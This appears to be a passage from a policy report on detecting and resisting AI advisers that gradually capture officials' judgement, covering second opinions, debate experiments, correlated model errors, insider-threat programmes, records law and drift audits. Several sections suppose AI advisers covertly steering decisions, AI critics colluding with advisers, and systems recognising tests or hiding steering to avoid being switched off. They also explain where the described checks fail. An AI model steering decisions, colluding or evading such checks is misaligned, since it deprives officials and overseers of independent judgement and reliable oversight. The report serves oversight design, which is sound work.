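The model builds on earlier work by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel about a single expert. Suppose a minister is setting the budget for a programme that needs between nothing and £100 million, with every amount equally likely, and her adviser always wants her to spend £10 million more than the programme needs. If she believed any figure he named, he would add £10 million to it, so she can't take his figure literally. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the programme needs less or more than £30 million, and she then spends £15 million or £65 million, the middle of each range. If the programme needs exactly £30 million, he would like her to spend £40 million, which is equally far from both amounts. He prefers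 the smaller budget if the need is below £30 million and the larger one if it is above, so he has no reason to lie about which range is right.

Adding a second adviser who wants £20 million too much does not help the minister. Like the first adviser, he wants too high a budget, so he gains nothing by exposing the first adviser's exaggeration. Krishna and Morgan prove that when both advisers are biased in the same direction, the minister does just as well by consulting only the less biased one.

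An adviser who wants too little spending has a reason to contradict one who wants too much. When two advisers have opposed biases, consulting both is better than consulting one, unless both biases are extreme. Together they may reveal the exact truth in some states of the world, even when neither would have revealed anything alone, but no arrangement in the model makes them do so in every state.

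In a 1999 draft of the paper, Krishna and Morgan found that the gain from opposed experts also disappears if an extreme expert speaks last, as a critic instructed to object to everything would. They also observed that the decision-maker would surely benefit from a second expert if neither expert knew about the other. This favours the blind design, although a capable system might guess that organisations sometimes seek second opinions.

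A ministry rarely knows its AI adviser's bias, so it can't just buy a system with the opposite bias. Two commercial assistants that both gain from pleasing their users probably both lean towards what the minister already thinks, in which case the second adds little. The ministry can create opposition by instructing a system to act as critic or debater, but its officials will know the opposition was assigned.

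### Sincere and assigned dissent

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that American presidents should hear advisers argue for competing policies before deciding. He required that the advocates have roughly equal information, staff and skill, that the president take part, and that there be enough time for debate. George also wanted a custodian who would bring in missing views and strengthen weak sides without promoting a policy of his own.

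An AI critic that receives only the first adviser's report does not meet George's condition of equal information. Someone also has to do the custodian's work of choosing the critic's question and documents. If the minister's office delegates that work to the first adviser because that adviser has already worked on the file, the adviser will control what its own critic examines.

Leaders can also use a dissenter to reassure themselves. George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War. James Thomson, who had served in the same administration, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues turned him into their in-house devil's advocate. They listened to him from time to time, felt they had considered the alternative, and continued to escalate.

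In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people told to play devil's advocate. Groups thought of more and better solutions when they faced a sincere dissenter. A devil's advocate also tended to prompt people to think of further reasons for their original view. One explanation is that people who know a colleague is playing a part defend themselves instead of looking for what they have missed, as they would if she really disagreed.

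Every AI critic is instructed to disagree, so officials may discount its objections in the same way. A blind parallel system has no such instruction, so if it recommends Birch, that is better evidence of a problem than a critic's objections to Alder, which the ministry would have received however good the bid was. Nobody appears to have tested whether officials respond to the two differently.

### Debates before human judges

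Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The proposal relied on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tests that followed, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help judges who could not read the text in question. In 2023 and 2024, debate was better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

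More recent experiments have asked people to judge questions on which they already held opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after reading AI arguments. Debates improved their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while a single AI consultant assigned to one side lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among judges who read a debate. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3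 to 48.8 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but judges still picked the wrong statement 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Several judges who voted separately did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined judgements made after a debate and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards brought no further gain. A ministry could therefore ask three officials to read a debate and vote without conferring, although this takes three people's time.

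These results compare debate with a consultant who argues for an assigned answer and is wrong half the time. Most real advisers are right far more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared several forms of assistance with consulting a modern AI system that could give the answer it considered best, and none did better. According to the paper, there was no known public test with human judges in which any such method had beaten a modern frontier model used this way. The experiments by Carro and colleagues are not such a test, because their consultant also argued for assigned answers.

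For capture, however, the assigned consultant is a useful comparison, because it behaves like an adviser that has decided on an answer before looking at the evidence. A debate at least gives the official the opposing case when her adviser is steering her, though it may waste time or even lead her away from good advice when the adviser is honest. An organisation can't tell in advance whether its adviser is honest, so it makes sense to keep debates for decisions where steering would do the most damage.

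When AI systems judged the debates in the same study, the results varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Small open models did not improve. In panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

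Human judges will also find the task harder as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four games in which a weaker supervisor oversees a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the stronger system improved. No judge in these experiments read debates for months or already trusted one of the debaters.

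### What happens when several advisers agree

A leader may ask several systems and see what most of them recommend. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this on 348 people in Japan. Each participant made 50 predictions, such as whether a person with a given job and education earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They made each prediction once alone and again after advice from one, three or five AI advisers.

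The advisers were simple statistical models called decision trees, each right in exactly 70 per cent of cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Tsuchiya and Baba picked trees that often disagreed on individual cases. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6 per cent with one adviser to 73.7 per cent with three. Three advisers also helped with the dating task, but not detectably with the reoffending task. Five advisers were not detectably better than one on any of the three tasks.

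Participants found unanimous panels much harder to resist than divided ones. The table covers cases in which participants started with the right answer and at least two of the three advisers on the panel were wrong.

| Task | Kept the right answer against all three advisers | Kept it when one adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

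Participants therefore showed far more independent judgement when one adviser dissented, but they were also less likely to accept correct advice. On the income task, participants who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 90 per cent of the time when a unanimous panel was correct, but only 46 per cent of the time when the majority of a divided panel was correct. The researchers did not assign the disagreements at random, and the advisers may have split on harder cases, so dissent may explain only part of the difference. When five advisers split three to two, participants' accuracy did not improve after the advice.

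One participant in the experiment wrote that the AI's repeated disagreement made the majority seem more correct, and another found repeated similar opinions "pressuring". The advisers had no relationship with the participants and no stake in the answer, so the pressure came only from the advisers' agreement with one another.

### How often different systems make the same mistake

Agreement between AI systems deserves trust only if they would be unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

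More capable models are not necessarily better checks on each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. An AI critic may likewise be too lenient with an adviser that reasons as it does.

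Measurements from 2026 confirm the problem in newer systems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two AI answers. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. To express how much evidence n judges provide, Hossain and colleagues use an effective number of independent judges:

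effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. The three models had a ρ of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise this above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

Other researchers have measured the correlation on different tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to forecast events. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared answers on 62 tasks.

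| Systems compared | Task | Correlation of errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight frontier models, excluding Claude and Gemini | 62 varied tasks | 0.90 | *Response drift across frontier large language models* |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 568 forecasts | 0.77 | Spiro |
| Different small models | Numerical estimates | 0.59 | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* |
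| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Claude and Gemini | 62 varied tasks | 0.12 | *Response drift across frontier large language models* |
| Frontier models and small open models | Choosing the better answer | 0.07 | Hossain and colleagues |

The studies define errors differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they show that buying a second system from a different company does not ensure that its errors will be independent. Claude and Gemini made nearly unrelated errors on one set of tasks and closely related ones in forecasting. The lowest figure comes from pairing a leading model with a small one. The small models in that comparison were right only 66 per cent of the time, so a ministry that wants an independent second opinion may have to accept a less accurate one.

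A majority vote among many systems can be less accurate than the best single system. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

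Comparing systems in pairs also understates how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2 per cent, more than twice what the correlations between pairs predicted. The figure rests on only 17 problems, and the paper is a company preprint. But neither voting among the models nor choosing one of them could have produced a right answer to those problems. An organisation can run a similar test by giving its AI advisers a few hundred old questions with known answers and counting how often they all fail.

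People may be more independent checkers than another AI system. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The community on the forecasting site Metaculus was also much more accurate than any of the three models, although its members could follow the news while the models saw only the question and its background.

These studies measured unintentional errors. A secret instruction to favour Alder would be unusual, so a competitor's model would probably not share it. Comparing the two systems' advice could therefore reveal such an instruction in either one, even if their errors are otherwise very similar. The second opinion would fail if both models had been trained on the same manipulated texts, or if someone had compromised both suppliers.

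### How a second opinion goes wrong

Two systems with unrelated errors will still agree if someone has framed the question badly. If the ministry sends a second system the assistant's brief about "one seamless record for every patient", that system will probably prefer Alder too, and its agreement will make the brief look sound. The official who arranges a blind opinion should therefore base the question on the ministry's original needs. She could also ask the second system what the tender ought to achieve before showing it any bids.

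A critic can lose its influence by objecting too often. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations have a serious flaw, and the critic objects to 9 of those 10 but also to 54 of the 90 sound ones. Only one in seven of its objections is justified, and a busy official will soon stop reading them. If the critic objected to only 9 of the sound recommendations, half of its objections would be justified. A ministry can let the critic report that it has no serious objection, limit the critic to its strongest point, and record which objections turn out to be right.

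When advisers disagree, the leader can pick the answer she already wanted. South Korean politicians did this with one chatbot by varying the question. Having two advisers makes it easier, and makes the choice look more respectable because she can say she heard both sides. Over time, she may stop consulting the one that contradicts her. More than half of the users in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to keep the affirming chatbot, which suggests many leaders would do the same. An official outside the leader's office should therefore choose and renew the second system. The leader should also record why she followed one adviser over the other, so that an auditor can see whether she always chooses the more agreeable one.

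AI systems might also cooperate against the people they advise. A critic and an adviser that deal with each other every day could settle into a pattern of mild objections and easy replies, without any explicit agreement. There are no reported cases of this among AI advisers, and blind opinions make it difficult because neither system reads the other's work. When a critic does review an adviser's report, the ministry can remove the adviser's name and sometimes insert a serious error to test the critic. If the critic repeatedly misses such errors, the ministry should replace it, whether the cause is cooperation or incompetence.

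A second AI opinion increases AI's influence on decisions even when it works well. If an official follows her first adviser in half of her decisions and a second adviser in half of the rest, AI determines three quarters of her decisions. In a debate, every answer she can choose is one that an AI system has argued for. Reading the exchange may also leave her less time for her human staff. She could be captured by the two systems together even if she is independent of each one. A check on reliance should therefore count all AI advice as one source.

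### When only another system can follow the argument

Some advice is too long or technical for any official to check. An AI system may recommend a design for an electricity market on the basis of 10,000 simulations and several hundred pages of analysis. A human expert might need months to review it, and the minister will have to decide sooner. A rival system could read it all in an hour and report that the result depends on one assumption about fuel prices. The minister's staff can then examine that assumption, which they could not have found themselves.

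The strongest case for using one AI system against another is that a long argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false step, and an opponent able to find that step can direct the judge to it. The judge then needs to understand only the disputed step. Debate was designed to work this way. The case is weaker if no single step is false, as in the records tender, where the assistant misled the ministry mainly by selecting true facts. An opponent can still supply the missing facts, but the judge has to weigh them all, which requires broader judgement.

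Speed and low cost also allow a second system to check far more decisions than people could. British officials, for example, could have a second system independently sort the 50,000 responses to the water review. They would then need to read only the responses that the two systems placed under different themes and, because the systems may share errors, a random sample of the rest.

A junior official who tells a minister that her favourite project is unsound may lose a promotion. An AI critic has no career to protect, so a ministry can ask it for objections every week without anyone suffering for them. Whether the objections stay frank depends on the supplier, which has a reason to soften them if it wants the minister to renew its contract.

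### What a rival system can protect

A second system that reviews one proposal at a time will probably miss slow influence, as human approvers do. But a system can also review a whole history that no official has time to read. Every six months, a ministry could give a system from another supplier all its tenders from the past five years and ask which criteria have shifted and what reasons the files contain for each shift. The system would probably notice that price's share of the score had fallen from 60 to 50 per cent. This would be a better use of a second opinion than routine criticism of each recommendation, though no experiment has yet tested AI systems on influence spread over months.

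Unlike the second system, the official who chooses between the two systems' answers usually has a history of trust in the first adviser. After a year of using it, she may prefer its answers because they sound familiar. Removing the systems' names and rewriting both answers in the same style would reduce this advantage. It would not help with beliefs she already shares with the first adviser, so someone who uses neither system should settle the most important disagreements.

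A rival AI adviser adds no new information if it reads only what the first one has collected. If it has access to raw records, it can recover facts that the first adviser omitted, but not figures that a ministry has stopped collecting. A second model therefore can't replace a statistics office, and a ministry that can afford only one of them should keep the office.

A second system can help reverse a shift by reviewing past decisions. For example, it could re-evaluate the original bids for the last three tenders and list the tenders in which it would have chosen differently. Officials can then reopen those cases while the contracts still allow it. But if they simply adopt the second system's answers, they will have replaced one adviser with another and will be no better able to decide without either.

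## Insider-threat programmes adapted to AI advisers

A second AI system can re-evaluate old tenders, but no one will reopen them until someone suspects a problem. Organisations with secrets or money to protect already employ people to look for problems among their own staff through insider-threat programmes, which governments designed to catch spies, thieves and saboteurs. An organisation adapting one to AI advice has to decide whether to watch the adviser, the people it advises, or both.

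### How a standard programme works

In October 2011 President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which requires US agencies with classified computer networks to run an insider-threat programme. Binding minimum standards followed in November 2012. The National Insider Threat Task Force, which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence chair together, writes the standards and checks whether agencies meet them. Its *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains both the order and the standards. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends 22 practices that organisations of any kind can use, based on more than 3,000 cases. It comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who run the CERT repository of insider incidents.

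In one of these cases, a senior analyst at a financial institution came to the office every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive. He and an accomplice sold the records, more than two million over two years. Each part of a standard programme might have stopped him:

- Access limits give people only what their jobs require. The institution had disabled flash drives on nearly all its computers, but the analyst found the one where they still worked.
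- Activity monitoring compares what people do with a baseline of normal behaviour, and 20,000 records every Sunday would have stood out. US agencies must be able to monitor all their classified networks, and staff with security clearance sign an agreement accepting this.
- Staff reporting relies on colleagues. US agencies must train cleared staff to recognise warning signs within 30 days of their arrival and every year after that. The analyst's employer noticed his Sunday visits but thought he was hardworking.
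- A central team joins the signals. The visits had an innocent explanation, but the visits and the downloads together did not. In US agencies, the team can draw on personnel and payroll files, travel records, financial disclosures and reports of contacts with foreigners.
- Response ranges from an internal inquiry to a referral to outside investigators such as the FBI.

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) recommends that lawyers, privacy officials and whistleblower-protection officials help design the programme, alongside security and personnel staff.

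The US definition of an insider threat could include a captured official, because it covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". However, it excludes the AI system advising the official, because an insider must be a person. The US standards for insider-threat programmes also leave the President and Vice President out of their definition of a cleared employee, so the training and monitoring duties do not apply to them, even though their capture could do the most damage.

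Most of the warning signs these programmes look for have little to do with capture. Gardner and colleagues collected cases in which a court convicted someone or found them liable. The most common stresses beforehand were dismissal and resignation, and the warning signs included disgruntlement and suspicious foreign travel. A captured official may be happy in her job, keep normal hours and open only the files she needs.

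Baselines also work poorly when behaviour changes gradually. Gardner and colleagues warn that an organisation that collects baseline data for too long may include abnormal behaviour in the baseline. If a ministry began measuring an official's decisions a year after she started using an AI adviser, it would treat her reliance on the adviser as normal. The ministry needs to start measuring before it introduces the adviser.

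### The adviser as an insider

An AI adviser has legitimate access to an organisation's files and often the trust of its staff, the same things that make human insiders dangerous. But it has no career, salary or fear of dismissal, and personnel security depends heavily on all three.

Vetting a person means looking at her past conduct and at pressures, such as debt, that might make her disloyal. For an AI system, the organisation instead has to investigate who owns the supplier, who can change the system's instructions and how the system behaves in tests. These findings go out of date faster than findings about a person because the supplier can replace the model overnight, so the organisation needs notice of each update and time to repeat its tests.

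Deterrence works on people who weigh what they might gain against the risk of prison or dismissal. Nobody has shown that threatening to switch off an AI adviser would make its advice more honest. If a system had aims that being switched off would frustrate, the threat might give it a reason to hide its attempts to steer decisions. The supplier, however, has revenue to lose, so a contract could require it to pay for an independent investigation if tests reveal a hidden preference, and let the customer leave without a penalty.

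An organisation can also test an AI system in ways it could not test a person. The health ministry in the earlier example could take 500 old bids, swap the names of Alder and Birch, and score each version with a fresh copy of its assistant, which, unlike a human scorer, would not remember the other version. If bids scored higher whenever they carried Alder's name, the ministry would have strong evidence of bias. As in the Bayreuth fund experiment, a neutral test would miss hidden instructions, so the ministry has to test the system exactly as the supplier delivers it. Even then, a system that favours Alder's kind of product would pass, and a capable one might recognise the test.

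For routine monitoring, the ministry could ask the assistant the same 200 questions every month and compare the answers. A sudden change would show that something had happened to the system, though not whether the new answers were worse.

The ministry can suspend an AI adviser within minutes, without a hearing or notice period. But copies of the same model may be working in other offices, so a problem with one is a reason to check them all. Suspension is realistic only if staff can still do the work without the system.

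### Staff as people an adviser might win over

Counter-intelligence officers, who protect an organisation against foreign spies, expect a foreign service to approach staff slowly, with friendly contact and small favours before any serious request. US standards therefore require training on how adversaries recruit insiders. An AI adviser that built up reliance before exploiting that reliance would work similarly, although it would offer useful answers instead of money.

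Contact reporting works for foreign diplomats because most officials seldom meet one. An official who consults an AI adviser 30 times a day would have to file 6,600 reports over a year of 220 working days. She could instead report only unusual events, such as the adviser criticising a colleague unprompted, urging her to act before others can comment, or discouraging her from asking someone else. Under that rule, the politician in the scenario about the disloyal aide would have had to report the first accusation, before the apparent confirmation arrived.

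Zeltser, in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, also favours specific triggers over general warnings. He compares "be careful with AI" to the old advice to be suspicious of links, which failed because people need links for their work. He wants staff to contact the security team whenever an AI tool suggests bypassing a procedure or recommends something outside normal limits, rather than argue with it. Slow influence could fail to set off these triggers, because an adviser that shifts a policy one percentage point at a time never recommends anything outside those limits.

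Debriefs could catch some of what reports miss. Officials who travel to hostile countries often talk to a security officer when they return. An official who uses an AI adviser could similarly meet someone who does not use it, perhaps twice a year, and explain several recent decisions without notes. The interviewer would ask where she learned the main facts, whom she consulted, and what the best argument against each decision was. If she can't state an opposing argument, or if every fact came from the adviser, she has probably stopped judging the advice for herself, even though the decision may still be right.

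Training could show each official their own record, for example that they changed their first judgement in 40 of their last 100 cases, each time towards the adviser's recommendation. This would be harder to dismiss than a general lecture on manipulation, which officials can easily assume is about other people.

Officials will admit to being swayed only if the admission does not harm their careers. Zeltser recommends exercises that reward people for reporting odd AI behaviour and do not punish those who were fooled. Separating debriefs from performance reviews would help for the same reason.

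### Who has adopted either approach

By late 2026 no government appeared to have written AI advisers into its insider-threat standards. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September, for the first time since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new guide covers AI used to manipulate or deceive employees, but not AI systems that work inside the organisation. Several security executives told SecureWorld that this was a gap, and one of them, Rex Booth of SailPoint, counts AI agents as insiders. The gap is real, although the executives work for security vendors and would gain from a wider definition.

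Guidance from CISA and its partners advises organisations to restrict what AI agents can access, manage their identities strictly and monitor them continuously. These measures suit systems that act on their own, but an AI adviser that only reads files and talks to a minister could comply with all of them and still steer her decisions.

No organisation appears to require contact reports or debriefs for AI advice. Both are still proposals, as are the name-swapping test, Zeltser's triggers and the use of officials' own records in training. Nobody has published a trial showing that any of them detects or reduces adviser capture.

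### Linking a decision to the advice behind it

Zeltser points out that organisations rarely link an AI system's advice to the action it influenced, if they record the advice at all. To reconstruct the influence, they would need to store several things under the same case number.

| What to store | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The official's question, word for word | Whether she asked a leading question |
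| The system, its version and the files it could read | What the advice left out, and who else relied on the same source |
| The full answer | Which facts and options she saw |
| Her own judgement before reading the answer | Whether she changed her mind, and in which direction |
| The final decision and her reasons | How closely she followed the advice |
| The eventual result | Whether following it was wise |

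The log would still miss some influence. If the official read the system's general briefing on housing in March and refused a housing grant in June, no case number would link the two. An auditor also needs to be able to search for everything the system told the official on a subject in the preceding months.

### What US records law requires

American law requires much less. An agency does not create a federal record merely by using an AI platform, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates to 21 August 2026. A prompt or answer is likely to be a record if staff save it in an agency system and use it for official business. Relying on it in a decision also counts in favour of keeping it. Text that stays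 on the supplier's platform may not qualify. Each agency makes these judgements itself, which FedScoop describes as a grey area.

Two of the rules make slow influence especially hard to trace. The first allows agencies to destroy an "intermediary" record, one that staff used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If an official turns an AI system's draft recommendation into a memorandum, the agency could probably keep the memorandum and delete the draft, although comparing the two would show how much of the thinking was the official's. Under the second, an agency's log of its staff's AI use does not become a record simply because the agency keeps it. The log becomes a record if the agency uses it in an investigation, but it may no longer exist by the time anyone suspects capture.

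One example in the guidance happens to illustrate framing. An employee asks an AI system about possible topics for a white paper, then changes the focus of her assignment and never uses the answers. Her questions and the system's answers are probably not records. But if the answers led her to abandon the first topic, the system influenced what the agency studied without leaving an official record.

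The National Archives' guidance covers agencies, not the president, whose records fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. Under the Act, the records a president creates or receives in the course of his duties are public property, and the White House must preserve them. Raskin and Garcia argue that the president's AI prompts and the answers "plainly fall within" this definition, as MeriTalk reports, though no court appears to have ruled on it. Even if they are right, the Act provides for public release only after a president leaves office, so historians might discover that an AI adviser had captured him only when it was too late to correct.

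### The privacy cost to staff

Complete logs of conversations with an AI adviser are more intrusive than most workplace monitoring. A record of which files an official opened reveals little about her thoughts, but her conversations may contain doubts about a minister, complaints about a colleague or a question about her health. Under European data protection law, as Gardner and colleagues summarise it, an employer must collect only the data it needs and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. An organisation that logs conversations to study the adviser's influence would therefore have difficulty using them later to discipline staff.

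Logs of conversations with AI advisers pose a particular risk to whistleblowers. An official who asks an AI system how to report her superior's misconduct identifies herself as a potential whistleblower to anyone who can read the log, perhaps before she has decided what to do. Executive Order 13587 forbids insider-threat programmes from trying to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing, but it protects her only if the people reading the log obey it.

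Staff who fear the log may turn to chatbots on their own phones, as they might under a ban on AI. The organisation could reduce this risk by automatically logging only the conversations attached to a case, and by requiring both a privacy official and an inspector to approve before anyone reads them. Most checks for gradual change need only totals, so the team running them can work without names.

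### Do people notice that advice has moved them?

Contact reports and debriefs depend on people knowing that an adviser has influenced them. Rahman, Cowan and Desai tested whether people do know this in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026). They had 240 people rank three real but anonymised pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, using evidence that supported several rankings. Participants then discussed the choice with an AI system that argued for a ranking picked in advance, and ranked the companies again.

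For half the participants, the system adapted its arguments to their values and circumstances while keeping its recommendation, evidence and order of argument the same. This adaptation raised the share who changed their rankings from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent and moved them towards the system's choice. For some participants, the system also matched its speaking style to their personality, but this had no reliable effect on their decisions.

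Participants who received the adapted arguments reported feeling more influenced, so staff reports could contain useful information, at least when an organisation averages them over many people. But noticing the influence did not protect participants, who changed their rankings anyway. They also rated the adviser no differently on any of seven measures, including trustworthiness, correctness and intelligence. An organisation that surveyed its staff about the quality of their adviser would have missed the change.

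Participants whose first rankings were furthest from the system's choice moved most towards it, even though they considered its advice less correct. They also had more room to move, which may explain part of this result. In an exploratory analysis, people with less investment expertise appeared easier to influence. If the same is true of officials, debriefs should start with those who are new to a subject.

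The experiment involved only one conversation, and participants could easily remember the ranking they had just given. After a year of small shifts in her views, an official may no longer remember what she used to think. In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman reported that school students whose views on a political issue had shifted in a discussion tended to remember their original views as closer to their new ones than they had been. An official with the same tendency could sincerely say in a debrief that the adviser had not changed her mind. Her written first judgements from the previous year would be better evidence than her memory.

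### Why a small shift is hard to detect

An organisation could ignore what staff say and look at their decisions instead. Suppose a planning authority decides 200 applications a year and has always approved half of them. It introduces an AI adviser that favours approval, and the true approval rate rises to 55 per cent. To detect this, the authority compares a group of decisions from before the adviser's arrival with a group from afterwards. The number it needs in each group is approximately

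n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates before and after. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent when nothing has changed, and 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, at 80 per cent. With rates of 0.50 and 0.55, n is about 1,560 per group, so the two groups together need about 3,120 decisions, more than 15 years of the authority's work.

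| Rise in approvals | Decisions needed in each group | Years of work in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 51% | 39,200 | 392 |
| From 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 15.6 |
| From 50% to 60% | 384 | 3.8 |
| From 50% to 70% | 90 | 0.9 |

An authority with good archives already has the first group and only has to collect the second, which would take almost eight years. If its archive were large enough to give the old rate exactly, it would need only about 780 new decisions, which would take four years. But the further back the archive goes, the more likely it is that a new law or a housing shortage explains the difference.

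Comparing each year with the one before is even less effective. If the rate rises by one point a year, a comparison of 200 decisions with the previous 200 has about a 5.5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, barely more than if nothing had changed. A large shift can therefore build up unnoticed, as it can when ten one-point reductions in the weight of price are approved separately. The authority should always compare new decisions with those from the same early period.

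Watching more measures would raise the chance of a false alarm. If the authority tested 20 unrelated measures at the 5 per cent level, it would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter level would reduce false alarms, but the authority would then need even more decisions.

Authorities that use the same adviser could combine their figures. Ten authorities making 200 decisions each a year would accumulate 3,120 decisions in about 19 months. A widely used adviser can influence more people, but it also produces more evidence of any general bias. The combined figures would still not reveal an adviser that steered only three decisions a year, or one that caused extra approvals for one developer and as many extra refusals for another.

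### Stronger tests

Testers could plant cases whose correct answers they already know. They could take a finished application, replace the AI system's recommendation with a plainly wrong one and send it to an official among her normal work, then intercept her decision before it took effect. If officials rejected 80 per cent of these recommendations when they judged for themselves, but only 40 per cent once they had become dependent, fewer than 30 planted cases in each of two years would normally be enough to detect the fall. The test needs so few because it measures acceptance of bad advice directly, whereas an approval rate also includes the many decisions that advice did not affect.

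The testers write the false recommendation themselves, so the adviser has no chance to recognise the test and behave well. The officials might still recognise it, particularly if the errors are clumsy. They might also resent the deception, so the authority should tell them in advance that planted cases exist. Like the errors planted for joint approvers, these cases are a poor test of whether officials would notice a slanted but truthful briefing.

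A comparison group consists of officials who do not use the adviser. If a new law raises approvals, it raises them in both groups, so the authority will not blame the adviser. Unlike sealed recommendations, a comparison group can also reveal changes in belief, provided its members don't read papers that the adviser wrote. The authorities would still need about 1,560 decisions in each group. If only a tenth of decisions went to the comparison group, the total needed would rise to about 8,700.

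Re-deciding old cases is the best-suited test for detecting slow influence. The authority takes applications decided before the AI adviser was introduced, removes the outcomes, and has current officials decide them again under the old rules without AI. Each new decision is compared with the original decision on the same case, so differences between easy and hard applications matter much less. Suppose 9 per cent of the cases change from refusal to approval and 4 per cent change the other way, a net rise of five percentage points in approvals. About 410 old cases would be enough to detect that rise, compared with 3,120 decisions in the ordinary test. At half an hour each, the 410 cases would take about 205 hours of staff time.

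Because officials re-decide these cases without the adviser, any change in their decisions reflects a change in their own judgement, which may have improved. To check, the authority can take old approvals whose results are now known and see whether officials now reject the projects that failed. Refusals are harder to assess because a project that was never built has no results. Some officials' views may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the adviser, so a few people who have never used it should decide the same cases for comparison.

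An authority could combine these tests in a drift audit, a regular check of current decisions against a fixed starting point. Each year officials would re-decide a sample of old cases and receive about 30 planted ones. The auditors should choose the samples at random and must not use the adviser to analyse the results. No organisation appears to have carried out such an audit for AI advice, so its cost and reliability are unknown.

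### What such a programme could catch

A standard insider-threat programme will probably miss influence that builds up in small steps, because it looks for departures from a person's normal behaviour, and a captured official's normal behaviour changes along with her judgement. A drift audit has a better chance of detecting this influence because it uses a fixed baseline. It would still miss an adviser that steered only a few important decisions. The name-swapping test and a careful reading of the individual files are better suited to those cases.

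The programme also depends on people whom the adviser may have influenced. Colleagues have no reason to report an official whose views they share, and a central team that uses the same AI system to search its logs might never see the relevant conversations. US programmes report to the head of the agency, the person an adviser would gain most from capturing. Sending the results of drift audits to an inspector general or a parliamentary committee as well would make them harder for a captured leader to ignore.

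Logs and old case files are valuable if the adviser cannot alter them. They record what officials thought before the advice arrived, which neither memory nor the current files can supply. They do not add new facts about the outside world.

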